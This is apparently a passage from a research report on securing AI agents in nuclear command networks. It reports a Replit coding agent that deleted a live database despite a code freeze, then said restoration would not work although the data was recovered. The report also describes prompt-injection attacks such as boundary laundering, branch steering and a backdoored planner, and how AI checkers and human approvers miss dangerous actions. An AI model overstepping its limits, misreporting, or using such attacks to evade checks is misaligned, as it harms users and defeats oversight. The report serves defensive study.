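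A blocked task at a bank delays someone, but on a launch network it could stop a genuine order from being sent. A design that blocks more than half of its legitimate tasks would therefore fail the "always" requirement by a wide margin. But a launch network has a short list of jobs that hardly changes, so engineers could write and test the plans for those jobs in advance and use a model only to read incoming text.

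Newer designs lose less of the agent's ability to complete tasks. Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori in a small programming language whose security properties they proved by computer. Randori first rehearses its plan on made-up data, and the planner can mark specific untrusted values as acceptable before the agent reads them. It completed 75% of the banking tasks with GPT-5.2 and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks across three models.

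In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) told the planner what the labels and rules were, so that it could look for a plan that obeyed them. With OpenAI's o3-mini, their agent Prudentia finished 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks without any human approval. Their earlier system finished 50.1%, and an agent that had to ask before every consequential action finished 24.3%. On a second test, which used websites, no attack on Prudentia succeeded, while attacks diverted an unprotected agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and the site. The second test suited the design because its tasks, posting a comment or upvoting a post, do not require the agent to read what strangers have written.

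Prudentia can also ask a person to approve a whole document at once, so an email containing ten tasks needs one approval instead of ten. This reduces interruptions in an office, but in a command centre one mistaken click would make the system treat everything in the document as trusted instructions.

CaMeL and Prudentia both assume that the planner is honest, but a planner with a backdoor could write a malicious plan before reading any untrusted text. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) examines this case in a partly simulated test where the attacker fully controls the model. With no defence, every attack succeeded and did the maximum harm, 10 out of 10. When ordinary code enforced permissions tied to the current task, the success rate fell to 23%, none of the successful attacks was severe, and the agent still completed 98% of honest tasks. Adding filters that look for suspicious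 text gave no further protection in this worst case and made another 4.5% of honest tasks fail.

### Ways around the split

Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the protection can fail when several agents work together, even if each one runs CaMeL. In their experiment, a coordinating agent asked a database agent for information about job applicants, then asked a notification agent to send a summary to a colleague. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address. The database agent and the coordinator kept to their plans, but the coordinator put the summary inside its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The notification agent's planner therefore read the planted instruction and added a step that emailed the data out.

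Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, and they prove that, under mild assumptions, any hierarchy of two or more such agents is vulnerable to it if even one tool returns untrusted data. They propose giving each agent separate channels for instructions and data, and having the interpreter keep anything that came from a tool out of the instruction channel. They ran 949 attacked tasks on each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and none with the two channels. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without any defence, but the attacks were a fixed set, and they do not take this result as proof that it would resist attackers who adapt.

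The remedy lowers performance a little. On a separate set of industrial tasks, ordinary CaMeL reduced the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and the two channels reduced it by a further 3.2. For the two strongest models, these losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points, so they may keep shrinking as models improve.

Boundary laundering matters for nuclear command because each post trusts the one before it, as launch crews trust the command centre. If one AI agent summarises field reports and hands the summary to another agent as a task, the second agent could mistake a sentence that somebody planted in a report for an instruction from headquarters.

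Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, found another way around the split, which they call branch steering. They worked with agents that operate a computer through its screen, where the planner writes a plan in advance with many branches, such as "if a cookie banner appears, close it". The researchers made advertisements that looked like cookie banners. The quarantined model reported a banner, and the agent clicked through to the attacker's website without departing from its plan. They tried two defences, comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and asking a second model to confirm, but some version of the attack got past each.

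A false missile warning would work the same way on an agent whose plan is to prepare retaliation options whenever sensors report an attack.

Planning everything in advance was also harder for these agents. They kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models when allowed five attempts at each task, but 28% on the first attempt.

The interpreter can have faults too. Garby and colleagues found that if a CaMeL program inserted an untrusted value into a longer text, the interpreter then treated the value as trusted. They also found ways for secrets to leak that the interpreter did not detect. A computer-checked proof, like the one behind Randori, rules out this kind of error, but only if the engineers label each source correctly and put checks on every dangerous tool.

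Some other tests were less encouraging. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted CaMeL's main idea to agents that type commands directly into a computer, and the adaptation barely changed how often attacks succeeded. A likely explanation is that a typed command can do almost anything, whereas CaMeL works best when each tool does one thing. The paper also tested Progent, which attaches detailed rules to each tool, and found that it cut the agent's usefulness by 64% to 75% on three of the four models where this was measured. The paper limits both conclusions to its own adaptations.

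In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), an attack designed to beat Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time and a standard attack 4.2%. Progent did much better than the filters and instructions that Nasr and colleagues broke, but the result comes from one hand-written attack on one weak model, and the researchers warn that the attack may have been poor.

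### Simpler designs and the Rule of Two

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six design patterns, and CaMeL is an example of the most elaborate one. The simplest is the *action selector*, in which the model turns a request into one choice from a fixed menu and never sees the result. Text in a file or a database cannot hijack such an agent, because the agent never reads that text, but the agent can do little more than a menu could.

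In the *map-reduce* pattern, a separate copy of the model reads each document and may return only a restricted answer, such as yes or no. Ordinary code then combines the answers. This would suit the message-routing agent from the earlier threat model. A separate copy would read each maintenance note and answer "working", "faulty" or "unclear" for the link that the note concerns. A planted note could lie about that link but could not make the agent close the others, so hijacking the model would gain the attacker no more than an ordinary false note would.

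Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends, as a rule of thumb for developers, that an agent have no more than two of three properties in one session until someone can reliably detect prompt injection. The properties are reading untrustworthy input, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change things or communicate with the outside. If the job needs all three, a person or some other reliable check should supervise the agent.

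The routing agent has all three properties, so the rule would require supervision. An AI that assesses missile warnings might have only two, and so pass, because it reads reports and sees secret data but does nothing except display an assessment. Meta says the rule does not cover "lower consequence" results of an injection, such as misinformation in the agent's answer. That ranking makes sense for an email assistant but not for a warning system, where misinformation in the answer is the most dangerous thing the system can produce.

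### Credentials made for agents

All these designs need a way to tell the rest of the network what the agent may do. This is usually a token, a string of characters that a service accepts as proof of permission.

Microsoft advises companies to give every agent its own identity, with a named human owner, and to build its permissions around small tasks, with separate roles for reading and writing. If an agent needs more permissions for one job, it should get them through a token that expires when the job ends, and every service it contacts should check the token again instead of relying on the previous service's check. In Microsoft's example of how permissions otherwise grow, a team gives an agent broad permission to read, someone later asks it to fix the problems it finds, and it gets broad permission to write as well, without anyone redesigning the role.

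Short-lived tokens help a great deal against theft but hardly at all against hijacking. Suppose the routing agent needs permission to close links for three ten-minute jobs a day. A thief with a permanent token could close links at any time, but if tokens last ten minutes, the thief has only 30 minutes a day, or about 2% of the time. A hidden instruction in a maintenance note, however, reaches the agent while the token is valid, because reading the note is part of the job.

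Task limits restrict a hijacked agent, since a token for closing link 3 won't close link 4. But they are a weakness in a force that must work under attack, because the agent needs a new token for every job. If the server that issues the tokens is destroyed or out of contact, the agent loses its permissions just when the network needs rerouting. The server also becomes a target, because whoever controls it can issue any token they like.

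An agent can act under its own identity or under one that a user delegates to it. Microsoft warns that teams often leave this unclear, so that after an accident the logs show which tool the agent called but not who authorised the call. As the two kinds of confused deputy showed, delegation limits what a junior officer can reach through an agent, but it gives a hijacked agent acting for a senior commander all of the commander's permissions. For anything near a launch order, it looks safer to give the agent its own identity with narrow permissions and to record whose request it is serving.

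Formal standards are at an early stage. In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues published a draft concept paper for NIST, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, it covers how organisations should identify, authenticate and control agents that act with little supervision, and proposes a project to adapt existing identity systems to them. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reported that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses, and NIST was still discussing its next steps in November. A defence ministry that buys agents now will have to write its own requirements.

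### An agent that can draft but not sign

In an imaginary command centre, an agent drafts messages and chooses the route for each one, but cannot sign them. An officer reads each draft and signs it on a separate device that holds the key. The receiving equipment discards any order without a valid signature. The agent has no access to the device, so an attacker who controls the model completely still can't produce a signature.

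| What the hijacked agent tries | Result | What would also be needed |
|---|---|---|
| Send an order that it wrote itself | Ends there, because receivers discard it | Nothing more |
| Alter an order after the officer signs it | Ends there, because the signature no longer matches | Nothing more |
| Send an old signed order again | Survives, because the signature is still valid | A number and time inside each signed message, which receivers check |
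| Put false content in a draft | Survives if the officer signs it | A way for the officer to check the content without the agent |
| Delay or drop a signed message | Survives | Signed receipts, and a second route outside the agent's control |
| Deliver an order to some units and its cancellation to others | Survives | A signed receipt from every unit for every message |
| Send a false report that needs no signature | Survives if people act on it | Signatures on reports, and another source for what they say |

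The design stops forgery. The remaining attacks fall into two groups, of which delay and loss are easier to contain because engineers can limit how long a message is held up. If each unit returns a signed receipt and officers resend by another route after 30 seconds without one, a hijacked agent that drops a message delays it by about 30 seconds plus the time to resend. The agent can also drop the receipts, but it can't forge them, so it can't make a lost message look delivered.

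False content is harder to prevent than extra actions, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also conclude using the example of an email assistant. A fixed plan stops a hidden instruction from making the assistant take extra actions, but the instruction can still alter the text of an email and sometimes its recipient. Isolating the model that writes the draft doesn't help, because that model has read the attacker's text. The altered draft could also carry new hidden instructions to the user's colleagues.

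For orders, the designer can remove most of this freedom. The officer picks the message type from a fixed list and enters the details, ordinary code assembles the text, and the agent only chooses the route. This method can't work for a free-text situation report, because the model is used to write the summary. The officer's signature on such a report would prove that the officer approved the words but not that they were true.

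### When the permitted action is the dangerous one

Least privilege limits the worst an agent can do, but it doesn't help if the one action the agent's job requires is catastrophic. In the test with a fully compromised model, 23% of attacks succeeded against task-bound permissions, and the average harm score across all attacks was 0.69 out of 10. If failed attacks scored zero, the successful ones averaged about 3, presumably because the tasks needed only permissions that could do little harm. If the task were to launch a missile, a limit that let 23% of attacks through would be inadequate.

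The two successful attacks on Randori illustrate the same point on a small scale. The user had asked the agent to read a file and pay as it instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The agent was therefore doing its assigned task with the file it was meant to use. Garby and colleagues report that this attack also succeeded in CaMeL's own evaluation, and they regard it as a limit of the whole approach. Blocking it would require either forbidding payments based on files, which makes the task impossible, or trusting the model to notice that something looks wrong.

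Designers' most convincing reply is to keep any agent that reads untrusted text from taking the dangerous action, a principle that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues set out. A design that lets an agent draft orders but not sign them applies this principle, which is also why nobody should build an agent that both assesses warnings and launches missiles.

Foerster and colleagues reply that a fixed plan still helps when an attacker can steer it. People can inspect the plan before it runs, and the attacker has to deceive the agent at each check in the plan. One fake banner was enough to misdirect a web browser, but if a plan requires several separate observations before a dangerous step, the attacker has to coordinate several deceptions. Requiring several observations would add little if they all came through the same model.

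Microsoft recommends extra human approval for high-impact actions. Kolluri and colleagues say that their label checks can replace human approval as a defence against attackers, but not against a model's own mistakes. How much human approval helps depends on how often approvers notice a false draft.

None of these measures is enough to protect a missile warning system. Garby and colleagues show how to limit what an attacker can convey through a quarantined model by restricting its answers to a short list. If the only permitted answers are "attack", "no attack" and "unclear", a hijacked model can pass on less than two bits of information. That is a tight limit by the standards of computer security, but the model could still falsely report to a President that missiles are on their way. Narrower permissions cannot remove that risk because the model's whole job is to make this assessment, so the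 warning needs an independent check.

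## Experiments on people and models as approvers

An independent check on a warning helps only if the checker would reject a false report. The checker could be an officer with a few minutes to decide or a second AI model. No public experiment has put launch crews or a President in that position, but researchers have tested members of the public, military cadets, programmers and AI models on smaller decisions.

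### Trusting the machine too much or too little

Automation bias, or trusting a machine too readily, leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, such as a false report of an attack. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable.

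Either tendency can be fatal. In 2003, faults in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot missiles contributed to two accidents that killed three people, and the military usually favoured the automated settings. In 1988, the combat system of the American warship *Vincennes* correctly identified an aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification and shot it down.

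*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on automation bias in a military task, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants learned to tell friendly military aircraft from enemy ones by their shape and practised five times. They then identified ten aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. After most answers, they received a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their minds. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right.

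Participants changed their answers after 23% of recommendations. For AI advice, the predicted rate was 20% among people who knew least about AI, 25% among people with a moderate background and 16% among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn argue that the middle group switched most because a little knowledge makes people overconfident about what AI can do. These differences are fairly small, and the rate includes people who changed a wrong answer to a right one. Participants had averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of 5 in practice, about the same as chance, so many had good reason to take advice.

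More skilled people seemed less easily swayed by the AI. Those who got every practice round right changed their answers after 18% of AI recommendations, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right. People changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, which hid more of the aircraft and had tighter time limits.

In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point took the same test. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares them with 702 civilians of the same age from the earlier survey who had also attended university. In the easier rounds, when the AI's advice was wrong, cadets switched to the wrong answer about 8% of the time and civilians about 18%. The cadets were also better at the task, with 77% correct during practice against 52%, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for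 that. The cadets took the test three years after the civilians, so they had also had more exposure to AI tools.

In the same comparison, both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, but that figure is probably misleading as evidence of strong algorithm aversion. The 236 cadets each did five easier rounds, and about four rounds in nine came with AI advice, which makes roughly 524 trials. The analysis counts 516, so it must include nearly every round with AI advice, even those where the cadet had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

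A less prominent result matters more for nuclear command. Cadets changed their answers about 8.5% of the time when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested, and 4.6% when the survey described it as still in testing. The description made little difference to civilians. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' trust as well judged, which it is if the description is accurate. But an agent is still certified as tested after it is hijacked, so officers who have learned to trust well-tested systems might be less suspicious of it. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Officers would therefore find it very hard to doubt a false warning from a system that had been right for 20 years.

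Other experiments differ on whether people are more inclined to follow an AI's advice or to disregard it. The Houston Herald describes one in which an AI gave random advice on identifying targets. When the AI disagreed with participants, they reversed their decisions 58% of the time in one trial and 67% in another, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%. But Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) quotes the abstract of a study of military decisions that found strong algorithm aversion, especially when an attack would cause heavy collateral damage. The Australian Army Research Centre reports that some people in its "shoot / no-shoot" simulations may not have considered the AI's information at all.

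A nuclear strike would cause more collateral damage than anything else a commander could order, so aversion might make officers doubt an AI that reported an attack. But the same doubt could lead them to dismiss an AI that correctly identified a false alarm, as the crew of the *Vincennes* dismissed their combat system.

Career concerns can also affect whether a commander follows an AI's advice. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point points out that a commander who trusts their own judgment over the AI's and is wrong may look negligent, while one who followed the AI can say they used the most advanced tool available.

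### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering many similar requests. The best data come from coding agents, which ask programmers for permission before running a command or changing a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the whole plans it presents for approval.

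Most of the commands are harmless and even a perfect reviewer would approve them, so a 97% approval rate does not prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore ran a controlled test with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

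If an agent has a 1% chance of being under an attacker's control, a human approver who refuses 13.6% of its dangerous requests reduces the risk only to about 0.86%. After the approver has reviewed 50 requests, the risk would be 0.95%.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code the agent wrote, the figure was still 61%. The 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems, where a failure could injure people or disrupt operations, reported approving actions without close review more often than the others for six of the seven types of action. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents also reported doing this more often, even after the researchers adjusted for how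 much they used agents. The survey relies on volunteers' accounts of their own habits, but it suggests that awareness of danger isn't enough to keep people careful.

In a preliminary study of 12 people for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), users were often unaware of their lapses in oversight. Poor approval requests make this problem worse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and found that human review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request did not explain what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine even if the script contains harmful code.

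Most people in these studies write software, but *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested 113 Americans from outside the software industry. Each supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group decided on every action. For a second group, an AI model approved eight harmless actions and referred the other ten, including all seven overreaching ones, to the participant. The first group approved 40% of the overreaching actions, and the second approved 46%.

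Some of these approvals may have been deliberate. More than 80% of both groups let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which was helpful but went beyond the instructions. Only 20% to 30% let it post publicly that the user was travelling. An officer might similarly approve a useful step that nobody had authorised.

### Several models, one mistake

If people tire, a government might use several AI models as approvers, but models tend to make the same mistakes. In some subjects, they may agree on wrong answers more often than the 60% rate Kim and colleagues found. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time.

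Voting did not solve the problem. The 15 models in that study were right on 84.3% of questions when they voted, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority often outvoted the models that were right. Letting any one model veto a decision would make use of those correct answers, but an approval system built this way would often obstruct genuine orders. Even the best model was wrong on 9.5% of questions, so at least that share of correct answers would have drawn an objection.

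Adding similar models to a group of forecasters helps little. If the errors of k forecasters have an average correlation of ρ, the group is equivalent to about k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent forecasters. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model, so ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. A simulated market of ten copies answered 67.6% of questions correctly, slightly fewer than one copy alone.

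By the same formula, the three models Spiro tested, which had a correlation of 0.77, are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, and adding more similar models could not raise that above 1.3. Spiro gives 1.3 for the three. By either figure, a government that bought three such models would have little more than one independent opinion.

Models also grade similar models leniently. When Kim and colleagues had one model grade the answers of others, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted mistakes that it would have made too. It also underrated more accurate models because it marked down correct answers that it would have got wrong. A weak AI approver could therefore reject good work from a better model, which matters for a force that must carry out every genuine order.

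### Reviewers that read the same text

A second model can fail because it makes an honest mistake, or because the text that misled the first model may also mislead the second. In *The One-Pixel of Reasoning* (2026), a model reviewed manipulated medical and cybersecurity material that had already led it to a wrong decision, and it missed more than four-fifths of the successful manipulations.

*How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes Anthropic's automatic checker, which can stand in for a human approver. The checker sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or anything the agent has read. If a hostile file instructs the agent to send passwords to an outside address, the checker never reads the file, but it can still see that the agent is about to send the passwords and block it. Hiding the agent's explanations also prevents the agent from persuading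 the checker to make a bad decision. When the developers let the checker see this material, it did worse at catching agents that exceeded their instructions.

The checker can't verify facts it never sees. In the earlier example of an agent that routes launch messages, the checker would see a command to close a link but not the maintenance note that prompted it. It could tell that nobody had ordered the closure, but not whether the link was faulty.

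The checker missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that the developers examined, it had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. A user who says "clean up" has not agreed to every possible deletion, and military orders can be just as vague about what they permit.

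### Teams in which nobody checks

Adding AI agents can also make each one less careful, which is the diffused responsibility that Sagan worried about among guards. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested for this in Claude models by comparing a single agent with a team of nine, in which a project manager divided the work among eight programmers. One task was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose how far to favour safety over cost.

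The teams' software generally caught fewer cases than a single agent's. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share caught was 59 percentage points lower. The gap was about 35 points for the next two models, and 1 and 5 points for the two least capable. But on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A government could not predict how a team would behave by testing one agent, or by testing the team on a different job.

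To find out why, the researchers had another Claude model read the records of each run. Agents in teams tested the complete program less often, and they were less likely to notice missed patients or to fix the problem once they had noticed it. Many kept to their assigned part and left someone else to deal with the harm. These behaviours accounted for 84% of the difference on the sepsis task, although the evidence was weaker for the news task.

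Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when they were instructed to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped only some models. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, let it change any file, and have the manager write down the safety requirements for everyone. In a third task, writing consulting proposals, adding an ethics lead outside the normal chain of command had a similar effect with the model that had shown the clearest gap.

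The experiment does not measure how a team would handle a hijacked member, because nobody was attacking these teams and all the agents were versions of Claude. Its remedy also conflicts with least privilege, because an attacker who hijacked the safety lead could change everything. In a launch network, the lead could instead be able to hold back another agent's changes, but not to make its own changes or delay an order.

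### The case for AI checkers

The strongest evidence for AI approvers comes from the same test in which human approvers did so badly. Anthropic's checker blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the 1,053 testers saw, while the testers blocked 13.6%, and the checker's performance did not decline as sessions got longer. It blocked 800 commands that a human had approved, while humans blocked only six that it had let through.

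The checker and a tester together would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%, just over half a percentage point more than the checker alone. Testers caught 15% of the commands that the checker caught but only 5% of those it missed, so the commands the checker missed seem to have been harder for people too. A person and a model therefore cannot be assumed to be independent approvers.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, because its agents can work for longer if they don't have to wait for permission. The commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas an attacker would try to make them look harmless. When the testing organisation Apollo Research attacked the checker with invented but realistic cases, the checker missed 12% of them, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. In another test, none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models with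 the checker on. But the attackers had developed those attempts against an older model, and few worked even without the checker. Earlier experiments on defences showed that an attacker who adapts to a particular checker can do much better.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes. It compared a checker with people who click through requests, and it says that replacing an attentive reviewer with the checker would arguably be a step backwards. It is hard to know whether an approver is attentive, since the testers who approved dangerous commands presumably did not intend to.

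### What makes an approver useful

The most promising improvement is to show approvers evidence that comes from outside the agent. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected a line-by-line comparison of the old and new code were less likely to approve several risky actions without close review, including destructive commands and access to secrets. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests also showing whether an action can be undone, which would help approvers decide where to focus their limited attention.

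A stated reason has more mixed effects. In the study that Schneier quotes, explanations reduced algorithm aversion and led to more thoughtful judgments. But a hijacked agent could also write a persuasive explanation. Kahn and colleagues note that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust among people who know little about AI. The safest reason is one the approver can check independently, such as "link 3 failed its last test".

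Fewer requests should reduce fatigue but do not guarantee better decisions. In Yan's study, a third group wrote standing rules in advance for four kinds of action and chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules. They received about 11 requests instead of 18, yet approved 67% of the overreaching actions that reached them. Part of the difference between groups could come from who chose to be asked, and Yan recruited some of this group later than the others. Still, the number of requests matters less than whether each one gives the approver a real reason to stop and think.

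Finally, someone has to be responsible for the decision. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends formal qualifications for people who operate AI decision tools in lethal operations, and a named officer in each unit who reports AI errors to higher authority. Srinivasan and colleagues' results support giving one party clear responsibility, at least among AI agents. The Modern War Institute's point about careers complicates this for human officers, because making them answerable for mistakes may make them more willing to follow the AI to avoid blame. The rules would need to protect an officer who rejected a recommendation in good faith.

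### From coding tools to launch crews

The tests come closest to different jobs in nuclear command, and their results transfer to some much better than others.

| Job | Nearest experiment | Share of false or dangerous items accepted | Main difference from the real job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a warning is real | Cadets and civilians given wrong AI advice about aircraft | About 8% and 18% | No lives at stake, and seconds to answer |
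| Approving an agent's routine changes to a network | Paid testers shown a dangerous command | 86% | Testers had little to lose and no military training |
| Acting as a second, automated approver | Anthropic's checker on the same commands | 11% | Commands were not designed to fool this checker |

Launch crews train constantly, are certified and watch each other under the two-person rule. Their main check is whether codes match, which leaves little room for automation bias. The coding studies therefore have little bearing on launch crews. They are more relevant to the technicians and operators who would approve an agent's changes to links or software, since those people would see many similar requests, nearly all of them harmless.

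Officers at the command centres judge a warning first, and then the President does. The cadets are reasonable, if young, stand-ins for the officers but poor ones for a President, who may have no military training and little practice with warning systems. Horowitz and Kahn's sample of ordinary adults may be closer in that respect, although a President would have experienced advisers on the line.

Time pressure would affect the two kinds of job differently. Approval fatigue builds up over weeks of routine, so an approver would bring the habit into a six-minute crisis rather than develop it there. Automation bias gets worse when people have no time to look for other evidence. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn in *AI Decision Support Systems* that military AI already produces recommendations faster than people can independently verify them. Six minutes is far longer than the ten seconds in the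 aircraft test, and long enough to call someone who has a separate source, if such a person exists.

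## Incidents: stolen credentials, agents out of bounds and defeated approvals

Participants in the experiments on approvers lost little by making the wrong choice. Outside the nuclear field, organisations have lost money, data and secrets through the same kinds of failure, and official reviewers or the companies involved have published accounts of several of these incidents since 2023. The targets had weaker protection than a launch system should have, but the losses were real, and the people who might have prevented them were busy with ordinary work.

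### A seven-year-old signing key

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government got into the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the American ambassador in Beijing. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The hackers had one of Microsoft's signing keys, so they did not need anyone's password. The fullest account is *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of government and industry experts.

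A signing key is more powerful than an ordinary credential. When a user logs in, Microsoft's identity system issues a signed token, and the mail server accepts any token with a valid signature. Anyone who holds the key can therefore forge a token for any user the key covers. If a launch network gave its AI agents short-lived tokens, whoever stole the issuing server's key could likewise forge tokens for every agent.

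Microsoft had meant the key to work only for consumer accounts and had planned to retire it in March 2021. Staff replaced consumer keys by hand, but the company stopped replacing them after a major outage linked to that process in 2021. It had no alert for keys that were too old. The restriction to consumer accounts failed because Microsoft, at customers' request, provided a single place to look up the valid keys for both consumer and business accounts without adequately updating the software that checked tokens. As a result, business email accepted tokens signed with a consumer key.

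Microsoft gave up a security measure because it had interrupted service. Although the company has no weapons, its decision favored the "always" side of the always/never requirement. By Blair's account, the Air Force left the Minuteman code at eight zeros out of a similar worry about delay.

The State Department noticed the theft before Microsoft did. Its security staff had written their own alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", using a log of mailbox access that came only with a premium licence. The alert had produced false alarms before, and this activity could have passed for normal, but the staff investigated and contacted Microsoft on 16 June. Microsoft's investigators at first assumed that someone had stolen ordinary credentials, and took ten days to discover that the hackers were making their own tokens.

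Nobody has established how the key got out. Microsoft investigated 46 explanations, including a quantum computer and an insider who copied the key when the company created it. In September 2023 it announced that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a file that records a program's memory when it fails. Microsoft soon realised that it had no evidence of this, but did not correct the announcement until March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board.

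Cancelling the key seems to have worked, since the hackers almost immediately went back to phishing for access to the same mailboxes. Microsoft (2025) later moved its signing keys into specialised hardware that replaces them automatically. It has also moved about 95% of the machines that sign business tokens to a better-protected type, according to a Microsoft progress summary based on its November 2025 report.

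The Cyber Safety Review Board called the intrusion preventable and found that other cloud companies already had controls that Microsoft lacked. It recommended, among other things, recording every token when it is issued, so that a server can reject a validly signed token that was never issued. Recording launch orders in the same way would be a good defence against forgeries, but a crew would need a connection to the records to check an order, and an attack might cut it. A force would need to decide in advance what a crew does with a validly signed order that it cannot check.

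### Tokens taken from a chat agent

Drift, owned by the software company Salesloft, is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Many of these companies connected it to their sales records at Salesforce, and Drift held an access token for each connection. In *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) reported for Google that hackers had used these tokens to export large amounts of data between 8 and 18 August 2025. Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected, according to CyberScoop.

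The break-in had started months earlier, according to Salesloft's summary of an investigation by the security firm Mandiant, reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*. The hackers had access to the company's account on GitHub, a site where programmers store code, between March and June. They then entered Drift's cloud environment and took the customers' tokens. CyberScoop noted that Salesloft's summary did not explain how they got into GitHub.

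Salesforce's access check worked as designed, because the tokens were real and Drift had permission to make the requests. The hackers took the credentials that the AI agent needed for its job. The model played no part in the theft, although most worry about AI agents concerns someone tricking the model. By breaking into the supplier of one chat program, the hackers got access to hundreds of companies that had connected it, a common-cause failure that no customer could have seen from its own side.

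Larsen and colleagues believe that the hackers mainly wanted more credentials, since they searched the stolen data for passwords and cloud keys. The internet company Cloudflare (2025) kept its customer support records in Salesforce, and people asking for help sometimes include an access token in their message. Decipher's *Cloudflare Details Salesloft Drift Breach* (2025) reports that Cloudflare searched the stolen data, found 104 of its own tokens and replaced them all, although it saw no sign that anyone had used them. An engineer could just as innocently leave a password in a launch network's maintenance log.

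On 20 August Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift, which would cancel the old tokens, but according to Krebs on Security (2025) the notice did not mention their theft. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's tokens the same day. Salesloft later took Drift offline, replaced passwords and other secrets, shortened sessions on its internal systems and cut privileges to the minimum each function needed.

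Drift's tokens included refresh tokens, which are used to get new access tokens when the old ones expire. If a thief also takes a refresh token, limiting access tokens to ten minutes achieves very little. The benefit of short-lived tokens in the routing agent example therefore depends on storing whatever renews them separately, preferably in hardware that will not release it.

### A code freeze that existed only in words

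In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent made by Replit. He had declared a code freeze, meaning nothing should change, and had told the agent to show all proposed changes before making them. According to SFist (2025), the agent deleted the live database anyway. When Lemkin asked about restoring the data, the agent answered that this would not work, but Fortune (2025) reports that he then recovered the data by hand.

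The agent had permission to delete the live database, and only an instruction in the conversation prohibited it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion "should never be possible", and the company began separating development databases from live ones automatically, "to prevent this categorically", as Tom's Hardware quotes him. Replit also added a mode in which the agent can only plan, and promised a code freeze that would hold. CaMeL and similar systems are designed to have limits of this kind from the start.

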